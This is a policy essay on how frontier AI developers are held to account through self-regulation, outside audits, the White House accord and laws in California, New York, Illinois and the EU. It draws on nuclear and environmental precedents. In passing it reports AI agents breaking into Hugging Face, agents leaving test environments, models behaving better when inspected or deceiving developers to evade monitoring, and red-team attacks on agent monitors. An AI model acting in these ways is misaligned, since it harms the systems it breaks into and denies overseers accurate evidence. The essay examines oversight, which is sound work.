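ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it requires a management system but sets no limit on harm. A plant must commit to obeying environmental law, but the standard doesn't require it to obey the law more often. Outside auditors visit most certified plants every year, though, which Responsible Care did not require.

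Potoski and Prakash (*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, 2005) studied 3,709 American plants subject to air pollution law, 151 of which had obtained the certificate by the end of 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 in which the government listed each plant as breaking the rules. Plants with middling records were the most likely to seek certification, so simply comparing certified and uncertified plants could mislead. Potoski and Prakash therefore estimated how likely each plant was to get certified, using its past violations, inspections, pollution and surroundings, then adjusted for this when estimating the effect of certification.

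Certification reduced the time a plant spent in violation by an estimated 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year. That estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, certified plants were in violation 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The margin of error is also wide, since the reported standard error gives a range of roughly 4 to 52 days.

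Still, the study is decent evidence that a process standard can change what firms do. Potoski and Prakash suspect that the management system helps plants that break the law through ignorance, while the audits catch those that would otherwise cut corners. Initial certification costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, so a firm is unlikely to seek it without expecting something in return. Managers and regulators told the researchers that the certificate had a good reputation, though mostly among officials and suppliers.

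The study doesn't show that ISO 14001 would work without environmental law. The government wrote the rules, inspected the plants and recorded the violations. More frequent inspections also made a plant more likely to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash say they don't claim that voluntary programmes can replace mandatory rules, or that this one would work if the rules were weaker. Nobody could currently run the same study on ISO/IEC 42001, because no government keeps a monthly record of which AI systems are unsafe.

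### When firms mean what they promise

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when firms follow through on a promise to police themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also more likely if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

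These two results conflict less than they seem to. A manager who promises to self-regulate only because an inspector has threatened the plant may do just enough to satisfy the inspector. A manager who volunteers is more likely to be sincere, but still has less reason to lapse if the inspector visits often and treats competitors the same way.

Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to self-regulate. Potoski and Prakash found some evidence of the opposite, since they estimated that certification helped plants with perfect records slightly less. That difference is too small to be strong evidence, and outside auditors may help plants with poor records in a way that a promise alone can't. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

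### Inspectors from the next power plant

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities later canceled about 100 planned nuclear plants, and the country licensed no new ones for 32 years, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a presentation by a former nuclear executive (Wallace, 2011). Before the end of 1979, the industry had founded INPO to inspect its own plants. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant has belonged to it since.

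INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how the inspections worked at that time. A team of 15 to 20 people visited each plant about every two years. Some were INPO staff and others worked at competing plants, which lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and checked maintenance, training, radiation protection and management against written objectives that INPO had developed with the industry. These objectives often went beyond what the law required.

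At the end of the visit, the team privately gave the company's chief executive a grade for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The company had to commit to specific corrections, and later teams checked whether these had worked. If a company didn't respond, INPO could go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

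The public didn't see the grades, but the industry's joint insurer could read the inspection reports. Wallace says the rating affected a plant's premium and coverage, and a suspended company would have had trouble getting any insurance. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also had the legal power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case then ordered a shutdown.

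INPO's authority took time to build. Some members challenged it in the first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave INPO more power. James Ellis, who has led INPO, also credits the attention of chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, and independence from both the members and the regulator.

The results look impressive. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their former level.

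These figures come from INPO itself, and they have no comparison group because every American operator was a member. Tighter regulation, better equipment and more experience may explain part of the improvement. The inspections also missed problems at the Davis-Besse plant, where the industry discovered serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. INPO blamed the damage partly on the plant's poor safety culture.

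The commission that investigated BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico considered INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, a possible model for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission argued an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, can depend on its worst members. But the commission saw that the model would be harder to copy in oil than in nuclear power, with its 26 utilities and 66 sites. It wanted the oil industry's self-policing to be "an important supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

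### Could AI developers copy it?

Five conditions seem to have mattered most. The entries for AI in the table are judgements about frontier developers.

| Condition | Nuclear power under INPO | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts all | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Few firms | Yes, 26 utilities | No, about 1,500 firms | Yes, but newcomers need no licence |
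| Outsiders can measure performance | Yes | Yes for pollution, but the codes set no targets | Only in part |
| Expulsion would hurt | Yes, through insurance | Hardly; nobody was expelled | No |
| Credible threat of law | Yes | Yes, but separate from the codes | Growing |

The chemical industry had good public data on pollution, and its self-regulation programme still failed to speed up members' progress, so measurement is clearly not enough by itself. But without the data, nobody would have known that the programme had failed. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them, so studies of AI firms' record have to count published documents instead of measuring harm.

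AI developers suffer less from one another's failures than nuclear utilities did. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California sued OpenAI, and unhappy customers could move to a competitor. In the model, that makes R larger for the firm at fault but gives its rivals little reason to police it. Developers surely know that a catastrophe that killed many people would probably bring strict laws for everyone, but they would have to cooperate before it happened, while competing to release the next AI system. Regulation had shielded the nuclear utilities from much of that competition.

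The small number of firms is more promising. The EU code's safety chapter is meant for so few companies that their heads of safety could all attend one meeting. But a nuclear operator needs a licence to open a plant, whereas an AI developer that is new or based in another country can ignore a developers' club. Anyone can also run and modify a model whose weights are public, and no club could inspect all those users.

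Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum is a weak threat for now, because a developer could carry on training and selling models without being a member. Insurers could change that by refusing to cover developers that fail an inspection, but they would first have to decide what they cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Competition law is another obstacle, since it often limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

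Governments could also make reputation matter more. Narayanan and colleagues describe how the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, uses public lists to put pressure on countries. They recommend that the G7 countries discuss an equivalent for AI. Such a list works only if people trust the judgements behind it, and for AI many of those judgements would depend on disputed tests.

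California and the European Union now have binding rules for frontier developers, so the threat of law is more credible than it was in 2023, when companies made their first promises to the White House. Short and Toffel's results suggest that close and regular inspection matters at least as much as the size of the possible fine, so an authority that mostly reads what companies send it would be a poor substitute for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

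The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on measurement. INPO's inspectors could count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and everyone agreed that fewer shutdowns and lower doses were better. A plant also ran for decades, so inspectors could compare it with its own past and with similar plants, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months. An AI inspector could count how often agents exceed their instructions or leave a test environment, but nobody has shown that a developer with a low count is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Like plant staff but unlike a reactor, a model may also recognise an inspection and behave better during it.

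Nuclear operators also had a stronger selfish reason to improve. A plant that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity, so much of what made plants safer also made them more profitable. In the model, this means b was large. AI developers have a similar reason to prevent everyday errors, which annoy paying customers. They gain much less from preventing rare misuse of their models, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

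INPO made its first overall assessments in 1983, before it had numerical grades, by relying on inspections and the judgement of team leaders and senior managers. AI developers could start the same way, by sharing reports of near misses and having experienced outsiders give each company's board a private assessment. The early grades would be rough, and insurers would be wise not to base premiums on them until they had seen whether companies with bad grades went on to have more accidents.

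## Can outside auditors supply the missing check?

Outside auditors can supply part of the missing check. With enough access, they can find out whether a developer kept its promises or held back bad results, which no test of the model can show. But they can't prove that a model is safe when nobody knows how to measure safety. The developer also sets the terms of the audit, which usually give it a say over what the auditors publish.

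### What an auditor can see

Suppose a developer announces that its new model passed a safety test, but the test is noisy and the model passes it only 30% of the time. If the developer ran the test six times, it had an 88% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.7^6) and could publish that result alone. An outsider who reran the test would learn something about the model, but not how many results the developer had discarded. An auditor could find that number in the developer's logs.

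In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues call for audits that go well beyond testing a finished product. Auditors can examine models used only inside the company, the developer's defences against theft, and how its managers decide on releases. They can also find out whether anyone pressed a safety team to approve a model early.

Auditors need to look at the whole company because one sound part is weak evidence that the rest is sound. Nothing in the written plan for Anthropic's cyber tests indicated that the models were online, but an auditor who also checked the network traffic might have found out months earlier.

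Outsiders have already found faults that developers missed. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and that the developers then fixed them. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the developer's own AI agents. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

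### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusion covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly one system | Best current practice; proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
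| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More direct checks and fewer assumptions | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | The same range, even if the company tries to mislead | Not yet feasible |

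Depending on the audit's level and scope, auditors may need access to a model's internals, its training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover exchanges with contractors. This gap shows how the levels might differ in practice. An AAL-1 auditor might test the filters on the public product and find that they work. An AAL-2 auditor might ask engineers which exchanges the filters leave out. An AAL-3 auditor might trace every route to the model without relying on the engineers' answer, and an AAL-4 auditor would notice the gap even if someone had altered the logs.

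Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1 because outsiders depend heavily on developers. Most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers do grant private access, they usually negotiate a separate contract, rarely publish its terms, and can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

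The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the records are complete as well as accurate. A developer could show an auditor accurate records of nine training runs and leave out the tenth. To catch this, the auditor would need a trustworthy account of what all the company's chips were doing, and that account couldn't reveal secrets useful to a competitor or a spy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools could analyse material too sensitive to share, but someone would then have to check the tools. Brundage and colleagues call for research on such methods and early trials at the leading companies.

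AI audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, review again after a major release or incident, and monitor the rest automatically.

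### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where an outside auditor must measure the pollution from certain plants every year and report it to the state regulator. The plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

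The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements to see whether the auditors had told the truth. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

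The plants responded by cutting pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator could close a plant for serious violations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Chimney emissions are also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. An AI auditor could please a client by interpreting unclear evidence generously, without inventing a number, and a second auditor would struggle to prove that the interpretation was dishonest.

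### Changing the auditor's incentives

An auditor faces a choice similar to that of the firm deciding whether to comply. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks it has a 50% chance of losing a year's fees if it reports a serious fault. Reporting the fault then costs it an expected $1 million. If being caught hiding the fault would cost it $10 million in lost clients, an auditor that cares only about money will report the fault only if the chance of being caught is above 10%.

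Frontier developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could choose each company's auditor and pay it a fixed fee. A developer could then no longer punish an honest auditor by taking its business elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent study of ways to make auditors less dependent on their clients' money. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

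An "auditor of auditors" would raise the chance of discovery. Brundage and colleagues base the idea on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from advising the company than from auditing it. The AI equivalent would be a non-profit with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards.

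Accreditation would also help buyers tell a competent auditor from a firm that merely claims expertise in AI. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades, with separate endorsements for specialities, since an expert on computer security may know little about biological weapons. But accreditation alone doesn't change auditors' incentives. Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval, yet their reports were mostly wrong about which plants broke the law.

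These reforms need more auditors than the field now has. Assigning auditors at random does little if only two organisations can do the work. Deep access also makes auditors a target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

### Insurers and public buyers

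Insurers and customers could require audits where no law does. A developer seeking cover for damage caused by its models might have to show an insurer its audit results, and a business that builds on those models might need the results too. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could give insurers the standard risk data they now lack. Some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI harm from their cover altogether.

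Insurance works best for damage that happens often enough for insurers to learn from it. An insurer can compare claims from a hundred companies whose AI agents leaked customer data and charge the careless ones more. It has no comparable claims for an AI-assisted pandemic, and the losses could exceed what it had agreed to pay. Insurers will therefore probably push developers harder to prevent everyday failures than to prevent catastrophes.

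Governments could require audits of the AI they buy without passing a general law on AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into public procurement, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to require their frontier AI suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A defence ministry can refuse to buy an unaudited model, at least if another supplier has an audited one that is nearly as good. If every leading developer refuses an audit, the ministry has to waive its rule or go without the best models.

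Companies that sell audits naturally support such demands. Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, and some of the co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI. The argument may still be right, but claims about how much auditing is needed deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's claims about its own safety.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of outside review is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI doing part of the research.

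METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR received scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

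Some of this information was available only inside the company. For example, Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. An outsider who follows only public releases can't see that a model has already spent months helping to build its successor.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a composite score based on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

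METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed that this was a subjective judgement. Staff estimates of their own productivity were less useful, because productivity can rise much more than the overall pace of progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

The assessment shows how much an immature measure limits even a well-informed auditor. METR's better access gave it more evidence than other outsiders had, but experts still disagreed about what that evidence meant, and Anthropic's own researchers had not agreed on an answer either.

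### Criticism and redactions

Access was more useful for checking what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which had calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

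The difference mattered because a doubling was the threshold in Anthropic's policy, and METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it by July. A reader of the public version could reasonably have thought the company was comfortably below the threshold, while the private version described the judgment as close. No benchmark could have revealed this, because the problem was how the company described its evidence.

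METR had criticised Anthropic before, in a May review of the company's February report (METR 2026). It found that a survey of staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

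But Anthropic controlled which parts of the new assessment the public could read. It had the right to remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. Readers know what kinds of evidence METR saw but can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence well.

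Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could well help competitors do the same. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much of the removed text contains such information. An independent reader with access to everything could check. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version of an audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

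Anthropic also influenced the scope. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check would have been a good test of a company that says it takes safety seriously, and an auditor could largely have counted the computing power, unlike the pace of AI progress.

### Is METR independent enough?

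On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out holding Anthropic shares. It also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Accenture's independence needs particular attention because it is also Anthropic's commercial partner in bringing Claude to business customers.

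Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

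METR doesn't need fees from Anthropic to survive, which counts in its favour as an outside auditor. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes it as a non-profit funded by donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It also published criticism of Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares, which is evidence that it doesn't just say what Anthropic wants.

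METR still needs access that only the developer can provide, and it admits that criticising redactions could make companies less willing to grant it. One member of the assessment team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, then received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. That is a sensible precaution, but companies and auditors will keep trying to hire the same people because the field has so few experts.

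Gyges' objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR can tell the public that a company has exaggerated or withheld something, but it can't order the company to delay a model. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. METR may have influenced that decision, though Anthropic had warned three days before the report that it might be about to meet the threshold.

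### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to let outsiders assess them when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both publish frontier safety frameworks, did not sign.

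*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the companies' four commitments. The controls must cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them under SpaceX's name instead of xAI's.

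| Commitment in September | Deadline published in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use | Roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure the company fixes problems | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
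| An independent board committee that oversees the controls and receives the auditors' reports | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The design is sound in principle. It resembles the division of responsibilities in the EU code, and the duty to report to a board committee gives an auditor a way to escalate findings that managers ignore.

### Auditors first, standards later

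The companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts on 2 January can examine the existing controls and the company's published promises, but may have no finished minimum standard to judge them against. If a company finishes its standards on 31 January and its board committee meets the same day, the directors will review compliance with rules that nobody has had time to follow, probably without an auditor's report.

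Hiring auditors early gives them time to agree contracts, set up secure access and learn how the company works. They might also point out, before the company adopts a draft standard, that it is too vague to check. The risk is that an auditor who helps write the standard will later have to criticise its own work.

The December statement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. METR took eleven weeks to assess one main question. At that pace, an auditor who started on 31 December would finish in mid-March. A company could hire an auditor on time, agree on a narrow task and still have no report by the summer without missing a deadline.

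A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord "nonbinding". Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Like the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, the accord depends on the companies' willingness to keep it. Its precise dates make it easier to notice when a company fails to do so.

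### Is the accord worth having?

Supporters can point out that the accord got six competitors to accept outside scrutiny without waiting for Congress. The audits will start more than a year before Illinois' law requires annual ones. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord's text leaves open the possibility that governments will later make the measures law. If the first auditors find serious problems, lawmakers will have better evidence when they decide what to require.

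Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but calls its lack of rules for auditors a critical gap. The signatories haven't defined who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore undergo a thorough investigation and another a friendly review of a few controls, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent checks on the quality of audits. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if such rules shut out less established competitors. The criticism is still right, because the accord leaves those terms undefined.

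Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra values outside review but worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "auditing". Developers rarely make standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to trust judgements they can't examine.

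Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that publication can't replace auditing, because some details would help criminals or competitors and many need expert interpretation. Both sides are partly right. An auditor can already check whether a company kept its test logs, fixed a known flaw or left a group of users outside its filters, but it can't certify that the chance of losing control of a model is below some limit when experts don't know how to estimate that chance. For such claims, publishing as much of the evidence as possible is more useful than an auditor's approval.

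The signatories could easily make the accord much more informative. Each could name its auditor, publish the scope of the work and a date for the first report, and let the auditor say what the company refused to show. The board committee could receive the unredacted report. Companies should also pay for auditors to return and check the fixes. After the exercise at OpenAI, the company said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this.

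## How much enforcement does the law now supply?

The law now supplies some enforcement, but very little of it tests whether a model is safe. California and the European Union can already penalise frontier developers, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. A company mostly breaches these laws by failing to publish a document, follow its own policy or tell the truth, and a bad result in a safety test is rarely a breach by itself.

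### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same scope. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, according to the 2026 legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's Attorney General will enforce some of the duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and repeat violations carry a higher penalty, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

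| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Strictest duties fall on | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
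| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models | Much the same | Test models, reduce systemic risks and secure the models |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | New state office and Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

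Illinois' SB 315 resembles the California law, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. If the company sees a 20% chance of getting caught, its expected fine is up to $180 million in the EU and $200,000 for a single violation in California. A developer that would lose $50 million by delaying a release for a month has a strong financial reason to worry about the EU fine and almost none to worry about California's.

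Laws in Europe and the United States define the most dangerous models partly by the computing power used to train them. Computing power is easy to measure, but developers with better algorithms can build equally capable models using less of it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

### A rule the company writes itself

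The safety framework that SB 53 requires must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds, specify which tests to run or require the company to hire outside assessors.

With each new frontier model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. Normally every three months, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models internally, including models the public may never see. The company may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes, but it has to justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years.

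SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how well a developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which probably protects a developer that relied on a respectable test later found to be wrong.

New York ended up with the same design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the first version of the law imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers responded by bringing it closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two now require identical frameworks and model reports, so New York has largely left companies to supply the missing detail.

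The duty to report incidents under California's SB 53 is narrow. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't require a report.

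### The incentive to promise little

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run a laboratory trial with at least 50 volunteers before every major release, while another promises "appropriate" testing. If neither runs such a trial, the first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't.

The risk of a breach also grows with the number of specific promises. If a framework makes 20, each with a 5% chance of being broken in a given year, the company has a 64% chance of breaking at least one that year (1 − 0.95^20). The fine would be small for a frontier developer, but the damage from a lawsuit and bad publicity might not be. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise the company to replace "will" with "may" wherever possible.

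A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how this can happen. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, the company says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog called the Midas Project found no such tiers for three releases between June and September, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control.

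OpenAI says it is confident that it complied and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. That is a weak answer if OpenAI promised tiers in that document and hasn't published any. But even if a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted one violation per release, the fines would total at most $3 million.

Without the published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the releases with, which is the best argument for this kind of law. SB 53 also requires a company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification, so it can't drop a promise quietly. But the law lets a company drop a promise openly, and wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its commitment to pause, as it did in February 2026.

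Staff can also use the text, because an engineer who can point to a sentence the company has violated is in a much better position than one who merely thinks the testing was poor. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and share them with directors every quarter.

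Business customers could write the framework into their contracts and claim compensation if the developer ignores it. This gives careful developers some reason to be specific, at least if customers read the frameworks and can choose another supplier. The laws will probably make companies more careful about following their policies without making the policies much stricter. New York's office could require more by setting minimum content for frameworks, and Illinois' auditors could complain when a promise is too vague to check.

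### The Commission's questions

The EU comes closest to testing safety directly. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, including by simulated attack. Under Article 92, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ["EU threatens AI providers with model recall"]).

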